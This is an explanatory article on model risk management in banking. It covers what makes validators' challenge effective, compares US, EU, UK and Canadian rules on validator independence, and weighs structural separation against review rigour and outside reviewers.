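# Effective challenge and the independence of model validators

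## What model validators do and what effective challenge means

A model validator checks a model that other people built and will use, and reports its faults and limits. Banks employ validators because they use models for many decisions, such as whom to lend to, what a trade is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. A wrong model, or a sound one used for the wrong purpose, can cost a bank money for a long time before anyone notices. Since 2011, bank supervisors in the United States have therefore asked for *effective challenge*, which means criticism of models by capable people who can get the models changed.

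People disagree about what makes challenge effective. Some trust the separation of validators from the business, some the quality of the review itself, and some reviewers from outside the firm. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems now face the same question, as their employees judge whether a system is safe to release while the employer waits to sell it.

### A scorecard from developer to use

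In banking, a model is a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published this definition in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers mostly know this "2011 guidance" by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

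A credit scorecard is a simple case. Suppose a bank makes personal loans of $10,000. Its scorecard gives each applicant points for income, years in the same job and past payment record, then converts the total into the chance that the applicant will default (stop repaying) within a year. At 600 points, the odds of default are 1 to 19, a 5% chance, and every further 20 points halve the odds. The odds are therefore 1 to 38 at 620 points, a chance of about 2.6%, and 1 to 76 at 640 points, about 1.3%. The bank lends to anyone who scores 600 or more.

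A *developer*, usually a statistician, builds the scorecard by fitting the points to the bank's past loans. The developer also tests it, looks for situations where it performs badly, and writes down the data and assumptions behind it. At this bank, all the past loans came from branches, where staff checked each applicant's income against payslips. The head of consumer lending now also wants to use the scorecard for online applicants, who simply type in their income. This manager is the *model owner*, the person accountable for the model's use and results. The owner must make sure the scorecard is validated before use and give the validator whatever information the work requires.

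The validator first checks whether the borrowers in the developer's data resemble the people the bank will now lend to, and whether another method would do better. The validator then compares predictions with outcomes on loans that the developer did not use. Suppose that the bank made 38,000 branch loans and 2,000 trial loans online in the same recent year, and that the scorecard gives both groups an average default chance of 3%. Of the branch loans, 1,140 default, which is exactly 3%. Of the online loans, 120 default, though the scorecard predicted 60. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation of that count would be only about 7.6 (the square root of 2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), so chance is not a plausible explanation. A bad year for the economy isn't plausible either, since the branch loans performed as predicted. The most likely cause is that online applicants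 overstate their incomes.

The validator records this as a *finding*, meaning a fault or limitation that someone must resolve or accept. The model owner has to respond to it, even if the developer makes the repair. Under the 2011 guidance, risk staff report findings to business users and senior management, with a plan for correction. If a deficiency is significant, the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted the bank to forbid the model's use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until someone fixes the problem. The bank should reject a model that can't be repaired. Here the validator might recommend approving the model for branch loans, and using a cut-off of 620 for online applicants until the developer refits the scorecard. Twenty points halve the odds, so the higher cut-off roughly cancels the error.

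In many banks the decision then goes to an approval committee of senior managers from lending and risk. The committee can follow the validator's advice or approve the scorecard against it, which is called an *override*. (Bankers also use this word when a loan officer sets aside a model's result for a single customer.) The bank can also grant an *exception*, a temporary permission to use a model that has not passed validation. The 2011 guidance allowed exceptions but called for deadlines and limits on use.

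A validator's work continues after a model is approved because customers, products and the economy change. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year. The agencies thought this especially important in good times, when loss estimates tend to become more optimistic and recent data contain little evidence of what a recession would do.

### The three lines

Many banks sort these people into three lines of defense. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, applied this arrangement to models. The business units that take risks form the first line. The model owner works there, and in many banks the developer does too. Independent risk management is the second line, and in a large bank it normally includes the validators. Its head is the chief risk officer, who oversees risk-taking across the bank. The OCC wanted this line to have access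 to the board of directors and to tell the board when it disagrees with a business unit about a risk.

Internal audit, the third line, checks the other two and reports to the board. Auditors check that the scorecard was validated on time and that the online lenders apply the cut-off of 620, but they do not repeat the validation. They also judge whether the validators are objective, skilled and senior enough, and whether they have good reason to report what they find. An auditor who has helped to validate models should not take part in the audit of the whole system.

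Small banks often do not have enough staff to do all this, and their developers and validators may report to the same manager. The handbook suggested extra controls for that case, such as sending disagreements to a management committee for a vote in which the shared manager does not take part.

### The 2011 definition and its three conditions

Banks need validators partly because the people who use a model are unlikely to challenge all of its faults. In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC saw value in users' questions but expected them to be one-sided, because people seldom dispute a result that favors them. A lending manager whose bonus grows with loan volume will protest if the scorecard turns away good customers, but has much less reason to protest if it lets in bad ones, since the damage shows up only later. Users also tend to look only at the parts of a model that affect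 their own results. They may even conclude that a model is safe because the decisions based on it have been profitable so far.

The agencies therefore made effective challenge a guiding principle. They defined it as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". An accurate report that changes nothing does not meet this definition. According to the agencies, effective challenge depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

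*Incentives* are a validator's reasons to look for faults and report them. The agencies expected these to be stronger when validators are more separate from model development, and when pay and corporate culture support criticism. In general, validators should have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. But the agencies valued independence only for its effect on incentives, and they accepted that developers and users might do some validation work, provided that an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks. They suggested tying validators' pay and performance ratings directly to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their reviews are. They said corporate culture helps when it encourages people to question decisions.

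*Competence* is the ability to find a model's faults. It requires technical knowledge and modeling skill, and the agencies added familiarity with the business that uses the model. The scorecard's validator has to understand the statistics and know how online lending differs from branch lending. The developer can explain a great deal, but the validator must not treat the developer as the only source or as an objective one.

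The OCC observed in its handbook that leading developers and validators have very similar skills and so tend to consult one another informally, which can erode the independence of both.

*Influence* is the power to get findings acted on. The agencies said it comes from explicit authority, stature within the organization, and support from higher management. Validators need the formal right to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings. The person they report to needs enough standing to make sure the bank deals with those findings properly and on time. Risk staff should also have the authority to restrict a model's use. A bank can quickly write authority into a policy, but stature and support are harder to provide, and a validator without them may find that authority difficult to use.

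### What happens when one condition is missing

The scorecard example shows why the agencies asked for a combination. In the first case, the validator has the skill and the authority but not the incentive. His bonus depends on lending profits, and he hopes to move to the lending division next year. He suspects that online applicants overstate their incomes, so he avoids testing their loans separately and tests all 40,000 loans together. The scorecard predicts 1,200 defaults and the bank had 1,260. The standard deviation is about 34, so the gap of 60 is within the range that a conventional 95% test accepts. He reports correct numbers and concludes that the scorecard performs as expected.

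Another validator might have no stake in the result, earn her bonus through careful reviews, and have the committee's respect, but lack competence in this field. She has spent her career on trading models and does not know that nobody checks the incomes of online applicants. She therefore sees no reason to separate the two groups, runs the same test on all 40,000 loans, and reaches the same conclusion in good faith.

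The two reports could be identical, so a committee member reading one of them cannot tell whether the validator avoided the problem or missed it, and would discover the fault only by asking to see the online loans separately. The remedies are very different, though. Different pay or prospects might have led the first validator to make the finding, while the second needed training or a colleague from consumer lending.

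A validator who lacks influence can find a fault and still fail to change the decision. This time the validator separates the groups, finds the 120 defaults and recommends the higher cut-off. The head of lending objects that it would spoil the launch of the online product, the chief risk officer does not press for the higher cut-off, and the committee approves a cut-off of 600 for everyone. The finding stays on file, so the bank knows about the fault. If it goes on to make 20,000 online loans a year with the same average prediction, it will expect 600 defaults and get about 1,200. At a loss of $6,000 on each, the extra defaults will cost about $3.6 million a year.

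The agencies did not call each condition strictly necessary. They wrote that challenge "may fail to be effective" without influence, and that competence is "a key" to effectiveness. Some faults are so obvious that even a half-hearted or inexpert validator would report them, and some model owners fix whatever anyone points out. The conditions matter most when a fault is hard to see and expensive to fix.

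### The guidance since April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew the 2021 examiners' handbook and a 1997 guide to credit scoring models.

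The new text keeps effective challenge and now assigns it to "objective experts" who have the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The competence and influence criteria are almost unchanged, but independence has replaced incentives, and the passage no longer mentions pay or culture. The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on how the bank organizes its risk function.

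The new guidance has a narrower scope and less force. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many models or complex ones. They state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Supervisors would therefore not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance by failing to validate its scorecard, but they might act if that failure led to reckless lending.

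The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so its principles apply to a scorecard built with ordinary machine learning but not to a chatbot that interviews loan applicants.

In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for such systems, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US administration's new term for AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster advised in a client alert, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. On the firm's reading, some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for generative and agentic systems, and banks may adapt the independence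 of their checks to what could go wrong in each use.

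## The view that validators must be separated from the business by structure

The 2026 guidance treats the rigor of a review as more important than the bank's organizational structure. Some supervisors outside the United States have put more weight on structure. They want different people to build and validate a model, and often want those people to have different managers. Some also want validators to be able to take a disagreement to the board.

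The case for structural separation starts from conflict of interest. Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), said in *Enterprise-Wide Model Risk Management for Deposit-Taking Institutions* (2017) that an independent reviewer has "no stake in the approval of the model". OSFI wanted the power to approve models to rest mainly with people independent of anyone with a direct stake, such as business-line managers. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) gives a similar reason in its guide to internal models. It wants banks to separate validators from developers to limit "conflicts of interest resulting in an ineffective challenge".

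Lenders gain from the loans that a model approves. Developers have a different stake, because they have to admit a mistake and redo the work if someone finds a fault. Developers who check their own scorecard also still have the blind spot that caused the fault. If they did not think about unchecked incomes while building it, they probably will not while testing it.

Supervisors can check validators' reporting lines much more easily than their objectivity. An examiner can see from an organization chart who manages the validators, from personnel files who sets their bonuses, and from board minutes whether they have ever appeared before the board. If supervisors only told banks to use objective validators, they would have trouble checking whether a bank had obeyed, because a biased validator's report can look just like an honest one's.

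Separation may also help a committee decide how far to trust a clean report, meaning one without findings. OSFI argued that a reviewer with no stake makes the whole control more credible. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new scorecards have a serious fault. If separated validators report 80% of these faults, 4 faulty scorecards and the 80 sound ones will get clean reports, so a scorecard with a clean report has a 4.8% chance of a serious fault (4 out of 84). If validators who answer to the lending division report only 40%, the chance is 13% (12 out of 92). These percentages are illustrative and assume that separation makes validators report more faults, which would take data from real banks to establish.

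Access to the board matters because a manager who is separate from the business can still suppress a finding. The Central Bank of the UAE asks for validators with the expertise and freedom to "express, hold and defend views" that differ from those of developers and management. They must also be able to present those views to the committee that oversees models, to senior management and to the board.

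### Why challenge from users is not enough

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC did not want banks to rely only on a model's users to question it, even though users see its results every day. The agencies expected users' challenges to be weak in some situations, and generally incomplete and asymmetric.

Challenge from a model's users may be weak when the model hardly affects their own results, when they expect a change to hurt their business, or when they regard any change as expensive or difficult. In the scorecard example, the head of lending has little reason to study the online loans while they are a small part of the business. Once they are a large part, a higher cut-off would reduce lending. Refitting the scorecard might also take the developer months.

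Challenge from users is also partial, because they watch what affects their own results. The head of lending watches the cut-off, which determines how many loans the division can make. But the bank may also use the scorecard's default estimates to calculate how much capital it needs, and an error there could leave the bank short of capital without affecting the head of lending's bonus.

The asymmetry is clearest when the scorecard has faults in both directions. Suppose it gives newly qualified nurses too few points because they have not been in their jobs long. They score about 580, which implies a 9.5% chance of default, but their real chance is 3%. The bank turns away 1,000 of them a year and loses $10 million of lending. Nurses complain, branch staff pass the complaints on, and the head of lending demands a correction.

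The scorecard also accepts online applicants who overstate their incomes. Because these applicants get their loans, none of them complains about the error. Suppose that 4,000 of them a year score between 600 and 620. Raising the online cut-off to 620 would end $40 million of lending. A manager paid by volume would lose four times as much from this correction as they gain from the correction for nurses, while the cost of the defaults falls on the whole bank.

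Over time, one-sided challenge can bias a model even if every complaint is justified. For example, a scorecard might overstate the chance of default by one percentage point for ten groups of applicants and understate it by the same amount for ten others. If the groups are equally large, the average error is zero. Suppose users then get eight of the overstatements corrected but only one of the understatements. The scorecard now has 11 errors instead of 20, but nine of them understate the risk and two overstate it. Across all 20 groups, it therefore understates the chance of default by an average of 0.35 percentage points.

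The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore told banks to consider the motives behind users' comments and to also seek criticism from people independent of the business line. This argument supports having a reviewer who does not share the users' interests, but it does not establish how many levels of management should separate the reviewer from the users.

### Who may report to whom

The ECB's guide answers this question in the most detail. It covers the models that banks use, with the ECB's permission, to calculate how much capital they must hold, including any scorecards used for this purpose. The guide explains how the ECB interprets EU law but does not add to that law.

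The ECB accepts three arrangements for separating developers from validators. In the strictest, they work in separate units that report to different senior managers. The ECB's guide describes senior management as the highest level or levels below the executive members of the board, so the two reporting lines would normally first meet at one of those executives, such as a chief risk officer who sits on the board, or at the board as a whole. The ECB expects large and complex banks to choose the most robust arrangement, which is evidently the strictest one.

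Less complex banks may put the development and validation units under the same senior manager, as long as each unit reports to that manager directly and their reporting lines do not cross at any lower level. A small legal entity may even keep developers and validators in a single unit under one head, as long as they form separate sub-teams and regulators do not class the entity as systemically important. EU law attaches extra conditions to both arrangements, and the ECB wants internal audit to check regularly that the bank meets them.

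The point where the developer's and validator's reporting lines meet matters because the manager there can settle a dispute before anyone higher hears of it. Suppose the developer wants an online cut-off of 600 and the validator wants 620. If they work in a single unit, the same manager listens to both, rates their performance and has to deliver the scorecard on time. One conversation with that manager may be enough to make the validator give way. A committee vote without the manager, as the OCC suggested for small US banks, would make this less likely. Under the ECB's strictest arrangement, the developer's manager has no power over the validator and has to persuade the validator's manager or take the dispute to board level. However, a board member will usually know far less about the scorecard than the head of the unit does.

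These arrangements separate validators from developers, but not necessarily from lenders. They also do not apply to models of counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a contract such as a derivative fails to pay. The ECB notes that, for these models, EU law makes one risk control unit responsible for designing the bank's system and requires that unit to be independent of those that originate or trade the exposures.

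The separation of building from checking also applies to outside firms. In a regulation on credit risk models, the European Union (2022) requires supervisors to verify that a firm helping a bank develop a rating system does not also validate it. The only exception is that a firm that developed the system from data pooled across several banks may help with validation tasks that require access to those data.

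The UK text is less specific about structure. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It is addressed to firms with permission to calculate capital requirements from their own models. According to the National Law Review's summary, validation should be ongoing, independent and effective, and should challenge both the development and the use of models. A senior manager is accountable for model risk management and for carrying out plans to fix its shortcomings.

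Neither expectation by itself determines who manages the validators. A bank could place them under the chief risk officer and leave developers in the lending division, so that the first manager both groups share is the chief executive. It could also place both groups under the chief risk officer, who would then be their first shared manager.

The lawyers Austin and Ariganello told their clients in *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management* (2026) that the 2017 version of Canada's guideline E-23 remains in force until May 1, 2027, when a version released in September 2025 will replace it. In the 2017 version, the regulator, OSFI, set stricter rules for banks that use approved internal models for capital. Their reviewers belong to the second line and report findings directly to the model approver, who may be a person or a committee. Other banks may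 house validation within a general risk management unit or rely on external auditors. A risk unit may also own models, so the reporting lines of validators and model owners at such a bank could first meet at the head of that unit.

The new version, OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. It requires the review process to be independent of model development, and lets institutions use internal reviewers or objective third parties. It prescribes no reporting line and omits the 2017 definition of a reviewer with no stake, though OSFI still asks institutions to maintain "appropriate independence and objectivity". When some institutions asked whether their home office must do the validation, OSFI replied that each institution should specify which units or individuals are responsible. Canada is thus moving toward the more flexible American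 position.

| Text | Institutions | Reporting lines | Where the lines first meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB guide | Large and complex | Separate units under different senior managers | Normally at board level |
| ECB guide | Less complex | Separate units directly under one senior manager | That senior manager |
| ECB guide | Small and not systemically important | Separate staff within one unit | Head of the unit |
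| Prudential Regulation Authority, SS1/23 | Firms with approved internal models | Independent validation, with a senior manager accountable for model risk management | Depends on the bank's structure |
| OSFI, until May 2027 | Banks with approved internal models | Independent reviewer reports findings directly to the approver | No level specified |
| OSFI, until May 2027 | Other banks | Validators may sit in a general risk unit | Possibly the head of that unit |
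| OSFI, from May 2027 | All federally regulated institutions | Review independent of development, by units or people the institution names | No level specified |

### Informal ties between developers and validators

An organization chart does not show who talks to whom, so the informal consultation that worried the OCC can continue under any reporting lines.

Suppose the scorecard's developer and validator studied together and meet for coffee every week. The developer mentions that the team plans to refit the scorecard in the spring and asks whether the online loans really need a finding now. The validator agrees to leave them out. The two still report to different senior managers, so an examiner who looks only at reporting lines will see nothing wrong.

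A defender of separation can reply that a developer who is the validator's friend has less power than a manager, because the developer cannot cut the validator's bonus or block a promotion. The validator also takes a risk by doing the developer a favor, since a validator's manager who answers for missed faults and gains nothing from the launch will want to know why the report left out the online loans.

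Rules can also limit what developers and validators do together without forbidding them to talk. Under the 2017 Canadian guideline, a reviewer may give feedback to the model owner but should not direct the model's development or take part in it. OSFI wanted this limit to preserve independent challenge. The scorecard's validator may therefore ask the developer how branches recorded incomes, as a good review requires, but should not help redesign the income variable and then validate the result.

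These protections work better against pressure than against agreement. After months of conversation, a validator may have come to share the developer's belief that the incomes are reliable, in which case there is no favor to refuse or pressure to report. Separate reporting lines also do little about career plans. A validator who hopes to join the lending division next year has a reason to please its head, even if someone else signs this year's performance review. The Federal Reserve and OCC allowed for such cases in 2011, when they wrote that separate reporting lines may support independence but that banks should judge independence "by actions and outcomes".

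## The view that the quality of the review matters more than the organization chart

In 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC went further and wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Their next sentence is about technical knowledge and modeling expertise, so by rigor they probably meant mainly skilled analysis.

According to this view, a validator's place in the organization neither guarantees a good review nor rules one out, and working near the developers often improves a review. A bank can hold this view and still keep its validators out of the lending division.

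### What the agencies changed

Most of the differences between the two texts are things that the agencies left out in 2026.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | "A degree of independence" from development and use | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Stake in the result | Validators should generally have none | No equivalent |
| Pay and culture | Both can strengthen the incentive to challenge | No equivalent |
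| Validation work by developers and users | Acceptable if an independent person reviews it and does further checks | No equivalent |
| Influence | Explicit authority to challenge and escalate, stature, support from higher management | Enough standing and influence "to effect any change" |
| Conflicts of interest | Banks should identify and address them | Banks benefit from clear accountability for them |
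| Challenge from users | Useful, but often weak, partial and one-sided | Useful |
| Internal audit's task | Includes judging validators' objectivity, competence, standing and incentives | Judging whether model risk management is rigorous and effective |

The missing sentences on pay could matter. Suppose a bank pays its validators from a bonus pool that grows with lending profits. A critic inside the bank could once cite the 2011 text, which recommended tying pay to the quality of validations. Now the critic has to argue that the bonus leaves validators too little independence to stay objective, and the bank can answer that its validators are professionals who ignore the bonus.

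The agencies have also dropped their warning that users rarely dispute results that favor them, and now say only that constructive engagement with users improves a model. In the scorecard example, the head of lending gives constructive feedback on behalf of the nurses but none about the online applicants.

The passage on conflicts of interest is harder to interpret. The agencies give a "misalignment of incentives between different reporting lines", such as those of developers and validators, as an example of a conflict, but supporters of separation want these incentives to differ. The agencies may only have meant that a bank should settle in advance who decides when the two groups disagree.

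Much of the 2026 position dates from 2011, when the Federal Reserve and OCC proposed judging validation by how critically people review the models. They suggested looking at the documentation, the problems that objective reviewers had identified, and what management had done about them. They added that a bank could show its validators' influence with a record of models it had changed because of their work. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), contains a shorter version of the same test.

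Most banks nevertheless read the 2011 text as requiring separate reporting lines, according to the software company Domino. Examiners may have encouraged this reading. *Responding to SR 26-2* (2026), a series by the software company MathWorks, cites a Risk.net report in which a former senior bank regulator argued that some examiners had treated the old guidance as hard requirements, and that the agencies were aiming the rewrite at examiners more than at banks.

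The words "rather than" are new, but structure may still matter. One of the validators described earlier tested all 40,000 loans together because his bonus depended on lending profits, so his review lacked rigor because of his position in the bank. If position affects how rigorously validators work, then the quality of validation does depend on structure. The agencies' sentence works better as advice to judge a review's quality by reading the review.

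### The costs of distance

The main argument for closeness is that distant validators learn things late. Suppose the head of lending first proposes in February to use the scorecard online, and the validator, who works in another building, receives the request in September, a month before the launch. By then the bank has made its 2,000 trial loans. The validator can see that too many of them defaulted but can only infer that applicants overstated their incomes.

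A validator who heard of the plan in February could have asked the bank to collect payslips from 200 of the trial applicants. By September the bank would know how much the applicants had overstated their incomes, and the developer would have had time to refit the scorecard. The validator would have helped plan a test without designing any part of the scorecard, which is within OSFI's limit that reviewers may give feedback but not direct development.

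Timing also affects a validator's influence. A change that means a little paperwork for the head of lending in February would delay the launch if it were made in September, so a validator who raises it late needs much more authority to get it made.

*Risk Management—the Revealing Hand* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2016) draws on case studies of seven organizations, including a retail bank given the pseudonym Saxon Bank. The bank's chief risk officer recalled taking over a department that was "so independent as to be totally irrelevant", whose staff criticized what the business had done after the fact. Someone who takes over a department has some reason to make the old arrangement sound bad.

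A comparison of Saxon with another British bank, Anglo, gives better evidence. Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013) reported in *How experts gain influence* that the two banks' risk groups had the same influence in theory, but in practice Saxon's did critical work throughout the bank, while few people noticed Anglo's outside its own specialties. Saxon's risk managers looked for important issues where they could apply their expertise, and built tools such as quarterly risk reports. They incorporated business managers' insights but kept control of the tools' design, and made sure everyone could understand the results. Anglo's risk managers were strong in only some of these skills.

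The academic version of this research, *How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015), followed two UK banks for five years and describes the tools as central to how risk managers compete for executives' attention. The scorecard's validator could similarly use a quarterly chart that compares predicted and actual defaults, with a separate line for online loans. The head of lending might help choose the format, but the validator would have to keep control of the contents, or online loans could soon lose their separate line.

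Formal position cannot easily explain the difference in influence between the Saxon and Anglo groups, since their positions were supposedly equal. This is good evidence that structure is not enough, but much weaker evidence that it is unnecessary, because neither group gave up its formal standing to become more influential. The researchers also studied whether risk managers were influential, not whether they were right, and some may be listened to because they rarely bring bad news.

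Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, found a trade-off between independence and influence. She studied two banks in detail and interviewed 53 risk staff at five others. Some risk departments concentrated on measurement and became distinct, independent groups of experts, but had little part in discussions of strategic risks that nobody could measure. Others relied more on judgment and seem to have deliberately kept their boundary with the business blurred so they could influence its decisions. Validators' work is closer to measurement, so they may lose less by being independent.

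Formal power isn't always necessary either. At the electricity company Hydro One and the toymaker LEGO, the chief risk officers led managers' discussions of risk but took no part in the formal decisions. *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer* (2016) describes two such officers who had limited authority and few resources and relied on informal networks. However, Kaplan and Mikes think this role works best where the job requires no particular technical expertise. That makes the role a poor guide for people who have to find errors in a statistical model.

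The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs uncrewed missions for the US space agency NASA, is a closer parallel. After it lost two Mars missions in 1999, it hired the engineer Gentry Lee to build a new system of risk review. Its reviewers know enough engineering to challenge project teams on technical questions, and they influence whether a project goes ahead. Lee believed he would not have received the authority or the money without the failures.

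Three of the banks in Kaplan and Mikes's research had a central group that watched the business independently, and other experienced risk managers who worked inside business units and advised them from day to day. A bank could divide validation in the same way, with one validator attending the developers' meetings and another, who stays out of them, responsible for the final report. The bank would have to pay for two people, and the second might still depend on the first for information.

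The risk systems Kaplan and Mikes studied had lasted at least five years and had active support from top management. Cooperation with the business probably works differently where senior managers don't want risk staff.

### Hostile reviews and competing teams

Distance can also damage relations between developers and validators. In *Model Validation Need Not Be a Blood Sport*, the credit analyst Hughes (2019) described a dispute that his team at an outside firm had to resolve. A bank's developers had built an unusual model, and its validators had rejected it after it failed some standard statistical tests. Hughes's team built an alternative, found it different but not clearly better, and approved the original. Their report explained why many of the usual tests were irrelevant to the problem. He considered the result a narrow win for the bank's controls, but an expensive one that demoralized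 everyone involved.

Hughes compared the usual arrangement to a fox hunt. Developers feel that validators attack every small choice, and validators worry that nobody will take a review seriously if it finds no faults. When a model is terrible, the business may treat the validators as villains and disregard their report. Under this pressure, a validator might write up 40 small complaints about the scorecard and bury the one about online incomes among them. The head of lending could then fix 39 of the small problems, leave the online incomes problem unfixed, and still claim excellent cooperation.

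His remedy is to have two independent teams build a model for the same task. The team with the better model documents it, and the losing team writes the validation report, using its own model as the main comparison. Most of the report's content comes from the debate between the teams. Both teams start out wanting to win, so each has a reason to look hard for weaknesses, and the losing team knows the problem because it has just tried to solve it.

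This would give validators competence and an incentive without relying much on reporting lines, but two teams can miss the same problem. Suppose each has a 50% chance of noticing that nobody checks incomes reported online. If the chances are independent, both teams will miss the problem only 25% of the time. But if both receive the same file of branch loans and trust the same income column, they will tend to miss it together, which could happen close to 50% of the time.

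Hughes expects the losing team to be more sympathetic because it faced the same difficulties. A supporter of separation would see that sympathy as a risk. The losers might also exaggerate the winner's faults out of disappointment, and the bank would still need someone disinterested to choose between the models. Hughes wrote from professional experience and offered no data on how the method performs, though banks could test it on a few important models.

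### Whether supervisors can enforce rigor

The most serious objection to the 2026 position is that an examiner can check a reporting line much more easily than rigor or objectivity. If a bank has 400 models and an examiner has time to read ten validation reports, the reporting structure is one of the few sources of evidence about the other 390. A standard that ignores structure may be impossible to enforce.

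Defenders of the agencies' position can answer that reporting lines are easy to check partly because firms can easily set them up for show. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article mainly about AI, notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit before their accounting scandals. Both existed on paper, but neither was designed to challenge anyone.

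Supporters of this view can add that rigorous review produces evidence, such as the changed models that the agencies mentioned in 2011. That evidence needs interpretation, though. Suppose one bank's validators record 200 findings in a year and model owners resolve 190, but 185 of those resolved concern missing paperwork. Another bank's validators record 20 findings and owners resolve 12, six of which change a model's estimates or restrict its use. The first bank resolves a higher share of its findings, but at most five of them changed a model or its use, compared with six at the second bank.

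This answer would be stronger if the agencies had kept the list of things to look at, but they dropped it along with most of the detail on structure. An examiner can still act against an unsafe practice, but a weakly reviewed model may already have caused harm by then.

### Reactions since April 2026

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had asked the agencies to withdraw the old text, and the American Bankers Association welcomed the new one as making room for responsible innovation. But MathWorks found more confusion than celebration among model risk teams, and reported that when the institute held a call with banks soon after publication, few were ready to commit to a plan.

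Advisers disagree about what banks should do with their validators. The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), thinks the agencies have "de-emphasized" independence and suggests that banks review any policies that require structural independence. Domino says banks can now place validators closer to model development if the review is rigorous. The consultancy KPMG sees the guidance mostly as a formal statement of existing good practice, and notes that many people in banks regard model risk teams as a bottleneck.

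RiskTemplate (2026), which sells compliance templates, accepts that rigor matters more than reporting lines but calls the change an invitation to weaken structures that banks took ten years to build. It advises banks whose validators report to the chief risk officer, separately from model owners, to keep that arrangement, because dismantling it has real drawbacks and only a theoretical benefit. It suggests using the new freedom for simple, low-risk models.

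Most of these advisers have something to sell, and their comments are better evidence of how banks could read the text than of what banks have done. RiskTemplate's advice is sensible for a bank that already has separate validators, because the bank can bring them into design meetings without changing whom they report to. A bank still building its validation team has more options. *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, from the industry association ProSight, advises that such a bank can defend using outside validators if they have the expertise and authority to challenge developers and model owners.

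## The view that reviewers should come from outside, and how banks outsource validation

A validator can work carefully and report to a different senior manager from the developer, but still depend on the bank whose models they review for their salary. Some researchers who study conflicts of interest think this kind of dependence distorts even honest people's judgment. If so, a bank that wants effective challenge has a reason to look for validators outside the bank.

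### Why honesty may not be enough

Most of this research concerns outside auditors, the accountants who check a company's published accounts. The company chooses and pays them, and can dismiss them. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that bias usually enters while the auditor is still weighing the evidence, and that the auditor doesn't notice. In their view, people who defend this arrangement with auditors misunderstand bias because they assume that an auditor first reaches an accurate judgment and then decides whether to report it. If that were so, bias would be a form of lying, and codes of ethics or penalties could stop it.

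Advocates of outside review rely on experiments by Loewenstein and colleagues in which participants read documents from a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Each participant played the plaintiff or the defendant and, before negotiating a settlement, privately predicted what an impartial judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than defendants, although nobody gained anything from a biased prediction. Paying participants for accuracy or having them write an essay for the other side had no measurable effect on this gap. Participants who were told about the bias came to expect it in their opponents but not in themselves. The bias shrank substantially when participants learned their roles only after reading the documents. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, later reported signs of a similar bias among professional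 auditors.

Employees should be at least as vulnerable as auditors, because an employee has only one employer and an auditor has many clients. Suppose the scorecard's validator has a fixed salary and no wish to join the lending division. He still likes his colleagues and knows that they are counting on the online launch. He sees 120 defaults where the scorecard predicted 60. Online applicants may overstate their incomes, or the trial may have happened to attract unusual customers. The second explanation lets the launch go ahead, and he may find it more convincing even though he is honest, so training him to be honest would not help.

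*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) adds two mechanisms that fit validators well. People are more willing to endorse a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves, and a validator's job is to accept or reject someone else's model. People also tend to stick to earlier decisions. If a validator calls the unchecked incomes a minor limitation in one annual review, he can't call them a serious fault the next year without admitting that his last report was wrong.

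An auditor's client usually wants a clean opinion to show investors, but a bank commissions validation partly to protect itself, because it bears the losses from a bad model. The head of lending may hope for a clean report, while the chief risk officer would rather hear about any faults. A validator employed by the bank therefore does not always work for someone who wants a clean report.

The evidence from real audits is also weaker than the theory. Moore and colleagues concede that they have only indirect evidence on whether a company's power to hire and fire its auditor lowers audit quality. Nelson, a critic, wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

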